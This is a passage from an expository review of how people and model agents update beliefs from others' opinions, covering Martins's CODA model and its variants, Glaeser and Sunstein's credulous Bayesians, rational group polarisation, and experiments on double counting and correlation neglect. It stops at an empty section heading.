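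The mixers are more certain than their estimates suggest, though. With counts of 466 and 36, a mixer gives a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷ to B deserving the larger part. It is this certain because, like the wisher, it treats every repeated look as a new sample. Changing the question doesn't remove this double counting, so the agent is now extremely confident that A should have more than half, rather than that A is better.

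Many questions, such as whether a defendant committed a crime, also cannot be answered with a mixture of options. Martins acknowledges in *Memory CODA* that when people really are looking for one best option, modelling them as seeking a mixture does not solve the problem of unrealistic certainty.

### The same neighbours, five rules

The table compares the rules on one case. The mother starts 55% sure of A and looks 200 times at each of four neighbours, who all choose A. Then all four switch to B and stay there. α is 0.7, and μ starts at 0.5 in the memory version. The distrustful mother thinks that 80% of people are honest and that the rest back the side she opposes 90% of the time.

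| Rule | Her belief after 800 looks | Looks at B-choosers before she switches |
|---|---|---|
| Basic CODA | doubts A by about 10⁻²⁹⁵ | 801 |
| Memory | doubts A by 1 in 420 | she never does |
| Thinks neighbours copy her half the time | doubts A by about 10⁻⁹³ | 254 |
| Distrusts those who disagree | doubts A by about 10⁻²⁷⁹ | 1,134 |
| Looks for a mixture | A should have 99.9% | 801 |
| Keeps one entry per neighbour | doubts A by 1 in 37 | 3 |

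The last row is a benchmark, not one of Martins's variants. In it, the mother counts each neighbour's latest choice once and replaces it when the neighbour switches. Her doubt stays at the level four independent judgements would produce, and she changes her mind as soon as she has noticed three of the four neighbours switch.

Giving agents memory removes the extreme beliefs but not the resistance to change, at least when the neighbours are the ones who change. If agents seek a mixture, their beliefs are less extreme but just as resistant. If they allow for their own influence, both extremity and resistance fall, but neither reaches a level that four neighbours could justify unless S is so close to zero that the agents have become copiers. Distrust makes agents slightly less certain and more resistant to change.

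The table omits stated probabilities because their effect depends too much on how confident the neighbours are. Stated probabilities make the numbers far worse, and they weaken an agent's resistance only towards neighbours who are at least as certain as the agent.

### Learning whom to trust

All these agents have a fixed idea of how reliable their neighbours are. In Martins (2013), in *Trust in the CODA model*, each agent learns it. The agent thinks that a given neighbour is either trustworthy, and right with probability α, or useless, and right with some lower probability w. Let τ be the probability the agent gives to the neighbour being trustworthy. The neighbour's reliability, as the agent sees it, is then

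r = τα + (1 − τ)w

and the neighbour's choice moves the agent's log-odds by ln(r/(1 − r)). The agent also updates τ. If it gives A probability p and sees the neighbour choose A, it multiplies the odds on the neighbour being trustworthy by

[pα + (1 − p)(1 − α)] / [pw + (1 − p)(1 − w)]

With α = 0.55 and w = 0.45, an agent who is 90% sure of A raises a neighbour's τ from 50% to 54% on seeing it choose A, and lowers it to 46% on seeing it choose B. When α and w are equally far from one half, as here, the agent treats the choice of a neighbour with τ below 50% as evidence against the option chosen.

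Martins let 1,000 agents meet at random, with starting beliefs anywhere between 1% and 99% and τ at 50% for everyone. This put r at exactly one half at the start, so an agent could learn nothing from a neighbour's choice until it had used its own belief to learn something about that neighbour. Beliefs therefore changed slowly. After 200 looks per agent, they were still spread over the whole range, whereas basic CODA agents on a grid hold mostly strong opinions after about 50. After 500 looks many beliefs were extreme, and by 1,000 few moderates were left. The population had split into two camps that distrusted each other.

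In basic CODA a fully mixed population always ends up agreeing, but here agents can divide even without borders between neighbourhoods. They agreed when initial trust was high and divided when it was low, with a fairly abrupt switch between the two. Moderate starting beliefs made agreement easier. When Martins set α at 0.70 and w at 0.55, so that even useless agents were right slightly more often than not, the population was close to agreement after 50 looks.

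Martins suggests testing the model's prediction that agreement comes quickly if it comes at all. A long period of doubt gives people time to become confident separately and then to mistrust one another. His agents were so much less certain in these runs than in basic CODA that he could use ordinary probabilities without them rounding to 1. But their certainty grew more slowly largely because early trust was weak, and trust rises among allies as they keep agreeing. Agents also resist changing their minds more than in the basic model, since disagreement from an opponent they distrust makes them even surer.

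### Room for "don't know"

People can often decline to choose. In *A middle option for choices in the Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions model*, Martins (2009) first let agents stay silent unless they were at least two steps from flipping. He started 4,096 agents on a grid within 2.025 steps of zero, so only about one in 80 spoke at first. Silence delayed the growth of extreme opinions, which after 100 looks each were slightly weaker than in a run without silence, but there were also fewer moderates. Clusters had spread from the few early speakers and grown large before they met, so fewer agents ended up on a border, where they would have seen both sides.

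He then made the middle a real third option, between A and C, with agents assuming that neighbours pick the best of the three 70% of the time. The outcome depended on b, the probability that a neighbour picks the middle when one of the ends is best. At b = 0.15 the middle was no different from the other two options, and each attracted about a third of agents. As b rose, the middle's share fell to about 8% at b = 0.25. Above that it recovered, and at b = 0.29 the middle survived mostly as a strip between A's territory and C's. At b = 0.299, A-choosers and C-choosers were never neighbours in any of 20 runs.

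The turning point depends on how an agent updates after seeing one neighbour choose A and another choose C. The A-choice raises the log-odds of A against the middle by ln(1.4/0.3), or 1.54. The C-choice lowers them by ln[0.3/(2(0.3 − b))], which is 1.10 at b = 0.25 and 2.71 at b = 0.29. The two changes are equal in size at b = 0.27. Above that value, seeing both choices pushes the agent to the middle, because it thinks anyone would be very unlikely to pick C if A were best, or A if C were best. Martins suggests that such buffers might reduce conflict between the camps. Beliefs remained just as strong, however, and agents at each end were more certain that the other end was wrong than that their own was right.

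Agents who choose the middle option can also become extreme in their certainty. In his 2020 paper on definitions of extremism, Martins simulated three and five options arranged in order, such as far left to far right, with each agent observing neighbours about 50 times. The agents assumed that neighbours' choices scatter around the best option, by a narrow or a wide margin. With a wide margin, the centre almost vanished. With three options and a margin of one option's width, seeing someone at an end raises the log-odds of that end over the centre by 0.69, while seeing a centrist lowers them by only 0.24. With half that margin, the shifts are 1.6 and 1.3, and the centre became the most common choice and formed large domains. Agents inside these domains saw only centrists and grew steadily more certain of the centre, until changing their minds would have taken a long run of contrary neighbours.

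## When is a group right to become more extreme than its members?

People who grow surer after hearing from others are often right to do so, unlike CODA agents, who are wrong to become certain. When all five friends had tips for school A, for example, one exchange of choices rightly raised their confidence in it from 70% to 98.6%. So a group can polarise without any member making a mistake. In *Extremism and Social Learning*, Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) calculate how large the correct shift is, and what happens when members overlook how correlated their opinions are.

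### Pooling independent evidence

In Glaeser and Sunstein's model, group members estimate a number, D, instead of choosing between two options. D might be the difference between the damages a court should award and the usual award. Before anyone has evidence, D follows a bell curve centred on zero with precision P₀. Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher precision means a narrower curve. Each of the I members then receives a private signal, which is D plus a random error with precision P₁.

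A member who knows only her own signal S should estimate D at P₁S/(P₀ + P₁). This is closer to zero than S, because a large signal is probably partly a large error. If the members share their signals and the errors are independent, everyone should estimate P₁ × (sum of signals)/(P₀ + I·P₁). That equals the average of their individual estimates multiplied by

I(P₀ + P₁)/(P₀ + I·P₁)

which is greater than one for any group of two or more. Perfectly rational members therefore move further in the direction they already leaned on average, which is Sunstein's definition of group polarisation.

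In Glaeser and Sunstein's example, P₀ is 4, P₁ is 1 and three people have signals of 0, 1 and 2. Alone, they estimate D at 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Together they should estimate it at 3/7, or 0.43, which is more than twice the average of their own estimates and higher than any of them. Even the person at 0.4 should move up after hearing two signals lower than hers. She thought most of her signal of 2 was error, so she expected the other two signals to average 0.4, but they averaged 0.5.

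The correct shift is larger when each member knows less. With these precisions, the multiplier is 2.1 for three people and approaches five as the group grows. If P₀ were 1 and P₁ were 4, the multiplier could never exceed 1.25, because each member's own signal would already have moved her most of the way to the group's correct belief.

### Decisions outside the range of the members' views

Better evidence should move a person further from her starting point, so a well-informed group's decisions should vary more from case to case than its members' separate decisions. In the example above, the standard deviation over many cases is 0.22 for individual estimates, 0.33 for the estimates of groups of three, and 0.5 for the true values. *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation* (Roux and Sobel, 2015) gives more general conditions for this pattern. The people are rational and want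 the same thing, higher signals call for higher actions, and the group knows more than its members do.

The size of the shift depends on the decision. Sobel (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions*, points out that in an investment or a bet, a cautious person hedges only because she is unsure. If a bet pays even money and each doubling of her money is worth the same to her, she should stake a share 2p − 1 of her money, where p is her probability of winning. Five people who are each 60% sure would each recommend staking 20%. If their evidence is independent, pooling it makes them 88% sure, and they should stake 77%.

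Guessing the number of balls in an urn is different, since even a perfectly informed person would choose some middling number. Groups can still shift if one kind of error is worse than the other. When overestimating is worse, a person guessing alone plays safe with a low number. A group is surer of its estimate and has less need to play safe, so if the evidence points upwards, it will tend to guess higher than its members did on average.

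*On the relationship between individual and group decisions* (Sobel, 2014) pools beliefs by adding log-odds, as in the example of the friends, but corrects for a shared starting point. Each member's evidence is the difference between her present log-odds and the log-odds everyone began with. The group should add up these differences and then add the common starting value once. Groups whose members now report the same beliefs can therefore reach very different answers if they started from different odds. The table shows what three people who are each 70% sure of A, on independent evidence, should conclude together.

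| Belief in A that all three started with | Belief of each member now | Correct belief after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 60% | 70% | 85% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 44% |
| 90% | 70% | 14% |

In the last row every member still favours A, but each has found evidence against it that was too weak to change her mind alone. Three such pieces together are strong enough, so a unanimous group should reverse its view. Someone who hears "I'm 70% sure" therefore needs to know where the speaker started. Sethi and Yildiz (2012), in *Public Disagreement*, study people who start with different beliefs that others can't observe. If those starting beliefs are correlated, discussion eventually brings out all the private information. If they are independent, some of it never emerges, and large groups end up disagreeing about as much as they did at the start.

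Separate pieces of evidence can also be useless until they are combined. One of Sobel's examples amounts to two people who each see one of two tossed coins and want to know whether the coins match. Each alone can only put the probability of a match at 50%, but once they share what they saw, they are certain.

Sobel generalises this. If an observer knows what each member recommended and what the group decided, but not the evidence behind the recommendations, then almost any group decision could be the right one, including one far outside the range of the recommendations. Assuming that members' signals are independent, and that higher signals point to higher answers, barely narrows the possibilities for a single decision. But these assumptions can be tested across decisions, because they imply that if every member recommends more in one case than in another, the group must not decide on less.

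When a group's decision is more extreme than its members' views, psychologists have often taken this as a sign of faulty reasoning. Sobel's result shows that this doesn't follow. The result doesn't show that such a decision is likely to be right, though, because he can assume whatever evidence would justify it. He also assumes that members share everything they know and agree on what they want, and he accepts that real groups often make bad decisions for systematic reasons.

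A rational group can also be less extreme than its members. In another of Sobel's examples, each juror has noticed part of the harm done to a plaintiff, an amount equally likely to be anything between zero and the true total. With one choice of prior, a juror who has found $100,000 of damage estimates the total at $150,000. If four jurors have each found about $100,000, all four recommend $150,000, but the jury should award about $120,000, because one of them would probably have found more if the damage had been much greater.

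### When the members share a source

So far the members' errors have been independent. Glaeser and Sunstein next suppose that a share κ of the variance of each member's error comes from a source they all have in common, such as a newspaper they all read. (They write ν for this share, which here is the step size.) The correct group estimate becomes

P₁ × (sum of signals) / [(1 + κ(I − 1))P₀ + I·P₁]

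Glaeser and Sunstein's "credulous Bayesians" use the same formula but replace κ with λκ. At λ = 1 they fully account for the common source, and at λ = 0 they treat every signal as independent.

Three people who read the same article all have a signal of 2, so κ = 1. Each alone estimates 0.4. The correct group estimate is also 0.4 (6/15), because the second and third signals add no information. Fully credulous members divide 6 by 7 and get 0.86. Members who allow for half of the overlap get 0.55.

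The next table extends this case to other group sizes. The typical error is the root mean square error over many cases, which would be 0.50 for someone who ignored all evidence and always guessed zero.

| Readers of the same article | Correct estimate if it implies 2 | Fully credulous estimate | Typical error they expect | Typical error they make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
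| 3 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.43 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.92 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

Three credulous readers already do worse than someone who never read the article. Their estimate cannot exceed 2, the figure in the article, no matter how many readers there are, because each hears the others only once. CODA agents' estimates have no such limit, because they also count repeated looks at the same neighbour as new evidence.

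Glaeser and Sunstein's first proposition is that lower values of λ make a group's estimates more extreme on average, increase its errors, and make members underestimate those errors by more. More overlap also widens the gap between real and supposed accuracy, provided that P₀ + I·P₁ is greater than λκ(I − 1)P₀. For three people with the precisions above, this condition fails only if λκ exceeds 7/8, which requires the overlap to be nearly total and members to allow for nearly all of it.

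Their second proposition concerns group size. If λ is close enough to 1, larger groups are always more accurate. If λ is close to 0, adding people makes the group less accurate once

I > P₀(1 + κ) / [2κP₀ − (1 − κ)P₁]

as long as the bottom line is positive. With one article behind every opinion, the right-hand side is 1, so each extra reader does harm. If a fifth of the error variance is common, it is 6. Credulous groups then improve until they have six members, with a typical error of 0.40, and a group of 100 is back to 0.44, hardly better than one person. Below a ninth, the bottom line is negative and larger groups never do worse.

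Mixed sources help credulous people most. Suppose ten people all rely on one article, and then five of them switch to an unrelated one. The typical error falls from 0.45 to 0.41 if they reason correctly, and from 0.73 to 0.52 if they are fully credulous. Glaeser and Sunstein use this to argue for a mix of political views on courts and regulatory commissions.

They think that credulity explains real groups better than correct pooling does. They argue that groups polarise when members learn only one another's conclusions, and that discussions of long-debated political questions, such as those in a Colorado experiment, offered little new information. The first reason is weak, because a bare conclusion can be good evidence, as the neighbour's choice of school was for the mother. The second is stronger, because pooling can't justify a large shift among people who already knew the same things.

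Members often can't tell how far their sources overlap. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) considers a decision-maker who knows how good each source is but not how the sources are related, and who wants the rule that does best in the worst case. It proves that one such rule always gives an answer within the range that the sources suggest separately. Three people who each estimate 0.4, and who fear they have all read the same article, can therefore stay at 0.4. That is too cautious if their evidence was independent, so a group needs some reason to think its members' evidence is separate before going beyond their views.

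### Can two groups rightly move apart?

CODA also produces neighbouring domains that grow certain of opposite answers, which is harder to justify for rational people than one group's shift. *Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2013) considers two people who disagree about a number and then see the same evidence. If both use Bayes' rule, consider the same values possible and agree on how probable the evidence would be under each value, the person with the higher expectation cannot move up while the other moves down.

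With two options, both people add the same amount to their log-odds, so they move in the same direction. With more values, the higher person can move up only if the evidence is at least as probable under the highest value as under the lowest, and the lower person can move down only if it is at least as probable under the lowest as under the highest. Both can happen only if the evidence is equally probable at the two ends of the scale. The same comparison then applies to the next values in, and so on to the middle. The evidence must therefore be equally probable under every value, so it moves nobody.

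Baliga and his co-authors find an exception for people who dislike not knowing the odds, and so hedge their predictions. Evidence changes how much these people need to hedge, so they must depart from Bayes' rule to keep to the plan they made beforehand. Two such people with strong opposing beliefs can then move further apart after seeing evidence that favours neither side.

The theorem applies only when both people see the same evidence, and agents in opposing domains see different neighbours. Rational people who see different evidence can also move apart. If three people with signals of 0, 1 and 2 pool their evidence, and three with signals of 0, −1 and −2 do the same separately, the gap between the groups' average beliefs grows from 0.4 to 0.86.

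Chance differences like this shrink in large groups, however. In Glaeser and Sunstein's model with independent errors and the same precisions, the typical gap between two single people is 0.28. It rises to a maximum of 0.35 between two groups of four, then falls to 0.14 between two groups of 100 because both groups' beliefs get closer to the truth. If each group instead has one article of its own, correct reasoners stay 0.28 apart whatever the group size, but two fully credulous groups of 100 are typically 1.36 apart. So when large groups disagree strongly about a matter of fact, the opinions within at least one of them are probably not independent.

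Rational people in different groups should also move closer together when they learn that they disagree, because the other group's view is evidence too. Glaeser and Sunstein make this point about religion, where people hold fervent beliefs even though they know millions of others believe something else.

Pressure to agree can push credulous groups further apart. In Glaeser and Sunstein's model, each member states a compromise between her signal and the group's norm. Suppose three people have signals of zero, the norm is 2 and each goes halfway, so they all say 1. A member who takes the others at their word estimates D at 2/7, or 0.29. In a group with a norm of −2, she would estimate −0.29, although every signal in both groups is zero.

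### The same evidence on several questions

People who see identical evidence can move further apart in their beliefs if it bears on more than one question. In *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026), two voters are unsure whether liberal or conservative policies are best on the economy and on immigration. The first voter gives a probability of 3/8 to liberal policies being best on both issues, 1/8 to conservative policies being best on both, and 1/4 to each of the two mixed combinations, so she is 62.5% sure of the liberal answer on each issue. The second voter has the same probabilities with liberal and conservative swapped.

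Both voters now learn that the two issues go together, which rules out the mixed combinations but doesn't show which side is right. The first voter considers the liberal package three times as likely as the conservative one, so her confidence in the liberal answer rises to 75% on both issues. The second voter's falls from 37.5% to 25%. Both used Bayes' rule correctly, and Danenberg shows that such a gap can persist even with unlimited public evidence. With two issues and two possible answers to each, essentially only evidence that links the issues in this way can have this effect.

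The two voters diverged only on the separate issues. Both doubled their belief in the liberal package and in the conservative package, so they responded identically to the combinations. Danenberg proves that no single piece of public evidence can make rational people diverge in the strongest sense, which would include diverging on every such combination.

People who learn from others' opinions often also have to judge whom to trust. Suppose one woman is 80% sure of A and another is 20% sure, and both hear a commentator endorse A. Each thinks he is equally likely to be someone who is right 90% of the time or someone who is wrong 90% of the time. His endorsement leaves their beliefs about A unchanged, but the first woman now thinks there is a 74% chance that he is usually right, and the second thinks there is a 26% chance. When he then takes a side on a new question on which both were undecided,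 the first becomes 69% sure that he is right and the second 69% sure that he is wrong. In Martins's model, agents who learn whom to trust split into hostile camps in a similar way.

Such examples make it harder to diagnose bias from experiments in which people's beliefs move further apart after they read the same material. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, argue that in many of these experiments an unbiased population would often polarise too. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2015), however, consider the results of their own experiment inconsistent with standard Bayesian updating, because more than half the participants moved further from the average belief after reading the same summaries. The disagreement is about whether readers could reasonably have had other beliefs, such as views about the quality of the research, that led them to interpret the same text differently.

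### Foreseeing one's own shift

Philosophers have raised a different problem. People can often predict which way their beliefs will move, but a standard Bayesian can't, because if she expected to become surer of something, she should be surer of it already. Before the mother learned her neighbour's choice, she saw a 52% chance that her confidence in A would rise to 74% and a 48% chance that it would fall to 34%, which average out at the 55% she already had.

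Rational group polarisation passes this test. In Glaeser and Sunstein's example, the woman with a signal of 2 estimates D at 0.4. She expects the others' signals to average 0.4, so she also expects the group to settle on 0.4. An experimenter who has collected all three estimates can predict that the group will move up from its average, but no member can. But someone who joins a group because its members favour A knows what she will hear, so their agreement shouldn't move her. If she expects to come out more convinced, she is making a mistake by standard Bayesian rules.

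Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, accepts that people polarise predictably but denies that this is irrational. He points out that under standard Bayesian assumptions, predictable polarisation is irrational whatever standards a person uses to weigh evidence. His defence therefore has to reject some of those assumptions, rather than appeal to reasonable differences in standards.

Dorst gives up the assumption that a rational person always knows what her evidence supports. Suppose a listener searches an opponent's argument for a flaw. If she finds one, she can confidently reject the argument. If she doesn't, she can't tell whether the argument is sound or she has missed something, so she moves only a little towards its conclusion. Over many arguments she will drift away from her opponents, and she can foresee this. Standard Bayesians reply that she should correct for the drift in advance.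 Dorst answers that each search can still be expected to make her beliefs more accurate, even if a long series of searches predictably pushes her one way.

This defence doesn't cover CODA agents. Dorst's listener gives less weight to evidence she can't interpret, whereas they count every agreeing choice in full.

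## Do people count repeated and dependent opinions as fresh evidence?

CODA agents count every repeated or copied choice as fresh evidence and move a full step each time. Psychologists and economists have tested these habits in people, mostly separately. Many people count repeats and copies as evidence, though they rarely give them full weight. They also tend to take smaller steps than the agents do.

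### One person repeating himself

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, ran six experiments on how repeating an opinion affects the people who hear it. In the first, 177 students read comments from a discussion among five New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land. Some read one favourable comment by Jim, some read three favourable comments by Jim alone, and the rest read the same three comments, one each from Jim, Mark and John. Everyone then estimated how much support the idea had.

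| | One comment by Jim | Three comments by Jim | Three comments by three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in the discussion group (1 to 7) | 4.66 | 5.43 | 6.22 |
| Share of New Jersey homeowners in favour | 57% | 66% | 72% |

Two extra comments from Jim raised the first rating by 0.77, while comments from two extra people raised it by 1.56, so a repeat counted for about half as much as a comment from a new person. A basic CODA agent would have given the repeats full weight, and a perfect Bayesian almost none. Weaver and colleagues report an average of 90% across their experiments, but that figure seems to compare the ratings themselves rather than the increases. On that measure, the rating after one comment from Jim is already 75% of the rating after comments from three people.

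The result held among the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people they had read, so losing track of who was speaking doesn't fully explain it. In another experiment, 305 students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian party. Half of them saw two extra copies of the email on the same page, as if the software had misprinted it. Those who saw three copies estimated that 44% of the party agreed with the writer, compared with 38% among those who saw one. The effect also held among students who knew they were reading copies.

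Weaver and colleagues say the effect comes from familiarity, because a view that comes to mind easily feels like one that many people hold. After reading Jim's opinion three times, students were quicker to recognise words such as "tree" and "nature", and the quicker they were, the more support they estimated his view had.

Knowing a group's position can stop repetition from raising estimates of support within it, but the effect can return within minutes. Readers of three similar statements from one member of the invented party estimated support at 63%, compared with 43% after one statement. When the same statements came from a Republican, whose party's position the students knew, repetition made no difference. Princeton students knew that campus opinion was against opening professional schools, and repeated calls for them from one student also had no effect when the students were asked immediately.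 Among those who spent five minutes reading an unrelated science article before answering, students who had read the repeated calls rated support at 4.37 out of 7, compared with 3.55 for those who had read one.

All these ratings measure how common people think an opinion is, whereas CODA agents become surer that it is true. A person can think a view is popular without sharing it. Weaver and colleagues mention a 1981 study by Harkins and Petty, in which one student's three arguments for compulsory final exams persuaded readers no more than a single argument did. They also cite experiments in which people judged statements more valid if they had read them before. Repetition may therefore change beliefs indirectly, by making a view look common and so more likely to be right, but the six experiments didn't test whether people think a view is more likely to be right when it looks common.

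### Several reports from one source

Repetition is harder to spot when it comes from different people who share a source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this with 234 participants, mostly students in Bonn, who earned more for accurately guessing how many items an imaginary container held.

Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of a number. In one task, the true number was 10 and the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. About two in five participants saw these estimates. The others saw A's 12 and the averages of A's estimate with each of the other three: 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the averages were calculated and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. Doubling each average and subtracting 12 recovers the original estimates, so both groups had the same information and should have guessed about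 7.75. A participant in the second group who treated the four numbers as independent estimates and averaged them would guess 9.88.

The median guess was 8 among people who saw the separate numbers and 9.1 among those who saw the averages. In nine of the ten tasks, the two groups' guesses differed in the predicted direction by more than chance would explain. In the baseline sessions, participants who saw averages earned about €2.70 less, which is almost half the typical performance pay. Tripling the pay made people work longer but did not improve their guesses.

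Enke and Zimmermann summarise each person's error with a number χ, which is 0 for someone who fully corrects for the shared source and 1 for someone who treats every message as independent. With separate estimates s₁ to s₄, where s₁ is A's, the guess is

average of all four + (3/8)χ × (s₁ − average of the other three)

Enke and Zimmermann report a median χ of 0.68 in the baseline correlated group. At that value, A's number gets about half the total weight, although the correct share is a quarter. At χ = 1 it gets five eighths, and the guess is typically about a third further from the truth than it would be with the correct weights.

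Most participants had a χ close to either 0 or 1, which the median does not show. In CODA every agent makes the same error, but here some people made it almost completely and others hardly at all. Those with better school grades and reasoning scores were less prone to it. The size of the error also varied between versions of the task, and median χ was only 0.24 when people could take as long as they liked over the instructions.

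Complexity had the largest effect. Median χ fell to zero with two computers and one average, but was 0.25 with two computers and three averages, which involved more messages but no harder arithmetic. Participants who worked through both the correlated and the uncorrelated version mostly gave the right answer. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people can do the arithmetic but often don't notice that a correction is needed.

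This evidence suggests that the mother who sees the boy next door in the same uniform again on Tuesday should have little trouble ignoring it. She is more likely to overcount the evidence when a dozen families praise a school and several of them heard about it from the same teacher. Yet most of the 800 steps in Martins's first simulation came from the simpler error of counting the same four neighbours' choices again.

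Enke and Zimmermann's task also limits how extreme anyone can become, because a guess that neglects the shared source still falls within the range of the messages. The same limit applied to Glaeser and Sunstein's credulous readers. Enke and Zimmermann asked participants for their best guess, not their confidence in it, so the result supports the double counting in CODA but not the certainty that follows from it.

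*The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments in which people were equally confident in a conclusion whether the sources that agreed on it had separate primary evidence or all relied on a single primary source.

### Opinions chosen because they agree

Agents in a CODA domain see agreement partly because they are surrounded by people who agree with them. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) tested how people respond to agreement that someone has arranged. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes the procedure. Participants estimated the calories in foods such as a bowl of rice, saw three other people's estimates, and could then revise their own. They also rated their confidence and could bet on being accurate.

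In half the trials, participants read that the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100. In the other half, they read that these were the estimates in the pool closest to their own. The selected estimates give almost no information about the food, because a pool of 100 guesses will usually contain some near any reasonable number. Yet participants became more confident after seeing the selected estimates but not after seeing the random ones. They bet on 58% of the selected trials and 42% of the random ones, although their judgements were more accurate after random estimates.

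Yaniv and his co-authors suggest that people undervalue independent opinions that appear to conflict and put some trust in agreement even when they know it is spurious. This is close to the error a CODA agent makes inside a domain, and participants made it even though the screen explained how the opinions had been selected. But they saw three opinions only once, so the experiment can't show whether their confidence would have kept rising.

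### Votes taken in turn

People are not always wary of opinions that they can see were formed in sequence. Richardson, Davis and Keil (2025), in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, review earlier experiments in which informants drew a ball from an urn with an 80:20 mix of colours and guessed which colour was more common. Participants trusted a unanimous verdict as much when each informant had heard the earlier guesses as when all had guessed privately. In other experiments, participants became sceptical if one of three informants dissented, or if all three had looked at the same ball.

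Their mistake was smaller than it sounds. Three private guesses that agree move an undecided observer three steps of ln 4, to 98.5% certainty. If the guesses are public and the informants are rational, the third adds nothing, as in the queue of friends, so the observer should be 94% sure. A rating scale may not detect such a small difference. The observer would also be right to treat public guesses as independent if she expected informants to stick to their own evidence.

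Richardson and colleagues gave people a more familiar reason to doubt a consensus. They described a team of five who voted one after another for a blue or a yellow model aeroplane. In one of three experiments, 246 participants learned that all five had voted for yellow, and half also learned that the first speaker was very popular. Participants gave their own opinions on a scale from 1 (definitely blue) to 20 (definitely yellow), with a midpoint of 10.5. Their opinions averaged 3.72 points above the midpoint when the first speaker was anonymous and 2.35 points above it when he was popular. Having a reason to suspect that the others were flattering the first speaker made people discount the consensus by about a third, but they still leaned towards yellow.

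In another experiment, 238 participants could see at the start that four members of a group privately preferred blue and one, who would speak first, preferred yellow. When the first speaker was popular, 88 of 118 participants expected at least one other member to switch publicly to yellow, compared with 46 of 120 when he was anonymous. The participants themselves still favoured blue, with equal confidence in both cases. People can evidently separate a public vote from a private belief when a scenario draws attention to the difference. CODA agents cannot, because their update rule ignores the reasons for a neighbour's choice.

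The unanimous vote also gives a rough idea of how far each vote moves people's beliefs. If we read the 20-point scale as a probability from 0 to 100%, an average of 3.72 points above the midpoint is about 70%. Five independent votes at α = 0.7 would justify 98.6%. A final belief of 70% means that each vote added only about 0.17 to the log-odds, which corresponds to α = 0.54. This is only an indication, because rating scales are not probabilities and some participants will have allowed for copying, but the gap between 70% and 98.6% is large.

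### The same people, round after round

None of these experiments has people repeatedly watching one another's choices, which is the feature that drives CODA. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) come closer in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*. They put 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City, into networks of seven.

The experimenters showed each group two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with the colours reversed, and picked one at random. Each participant saw a single ball, whose colour matched the bag's majority colour five times out of seven, and guessed the bag. In every later round, participants saw their neighbours' earlier guesses and guessed again, for six rounds on average. They had a map of the whole network and kept a written record of their neighbours' guesses, so forgetfulness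 can't explain their errors. They couldn't talk, and they saw no further balls.

A Bayesian in this game works out what each guess reveals about the balls and ignores guesses that reveal nothing new. Chandrasekhar and colleagues compare this with DeGroot learning, in which people adopt whichever colour most of their neighbourhood, including themselves, guessed in the last round. The two rules can lead to different guesses in groups that the paper calls clans, whose members each have more links inside the group than outside it. Suppose three friends are linked to one another and each has one outside contact. If all three draw the wrong colour, which has a probability of about 2%, DeGroot learners will keep guessing it for ever, because at least two of each person's three contacts will always agree with them.

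The table shows how often participants made four errors, counting only situations in which each could occur.

| Error | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stays on a wrong guess when Bayesians would have moved | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Someone responds to a neighbour who can't know anything that she doesn't | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| Someone who could have worked out the majority of the balls abandons it to follow her neighbours | 94.5% | 60.0% |
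| Someone fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything she sees, and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |

The second row is the most direct test of double counting. If all of Ravi's contacts are also Priya's contacts, any change in his guess after the first can only reflect guesses she has already seen. A Bayesian in Priya's position ignores these changes, even if she doubts that other people are rational. The villagers nearly always responded to them, and the students did so more than half the time. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points, so the true shares could be quite different.

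Such errors would matter outside the laboratory if real networks contain clans. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated DeGroot learning on networks from Indian villages, and on average 20 to 25% of people got stuck on the wrong answer.

Smaller networks may give people less trouble. The same paper mentions an experiment by Choi, Gale and Kariv in which behaviour in groups of three was consistent with Bayesian learning, and one by Corazzini and colleagues in which people in groups of four passed on numbers and the resulting averages showed double counting. Mengel and Grimm also compared the two kinds of learning in a laboratory, but their participants faced a harder problem because they didn't know the shape of the network. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) found that seeing more earlier guesses made people more accurate when those guesses did not depend on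 one another through common social information.

People do reuse their neighbours' guesses, as CODA assumes, and clans get stuck much as its domains do. But the results give less support to CODA's assumption that people add up the guesses from every round. A DeGroot learner uses only the last round, so if a participant's neighbours guess yellow for four rounds and then all switch to blue, a DeGroot learner switches in the next round, while a CODA agent holds on for several more. When DeGroot learning called for a change of guess (third row of the table), the villagers made that change 94.5% of the time. This suggests that earlier rounds of agreement had not made them slow to change their guesses, although six rounds leave little time for resistance to build up.

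The participants also didn't say how sure they were. If the three friends in the wrong clan counted like CODA agents, each would have gone from 71% sure to 99.6% sure by the sixth guess. They would have made the same guesses if they had stayed at 71%. Telling these two possibilities apart would take a game with many more rounds that asked for probabilities as well as guesses.

### People also give others too little weight

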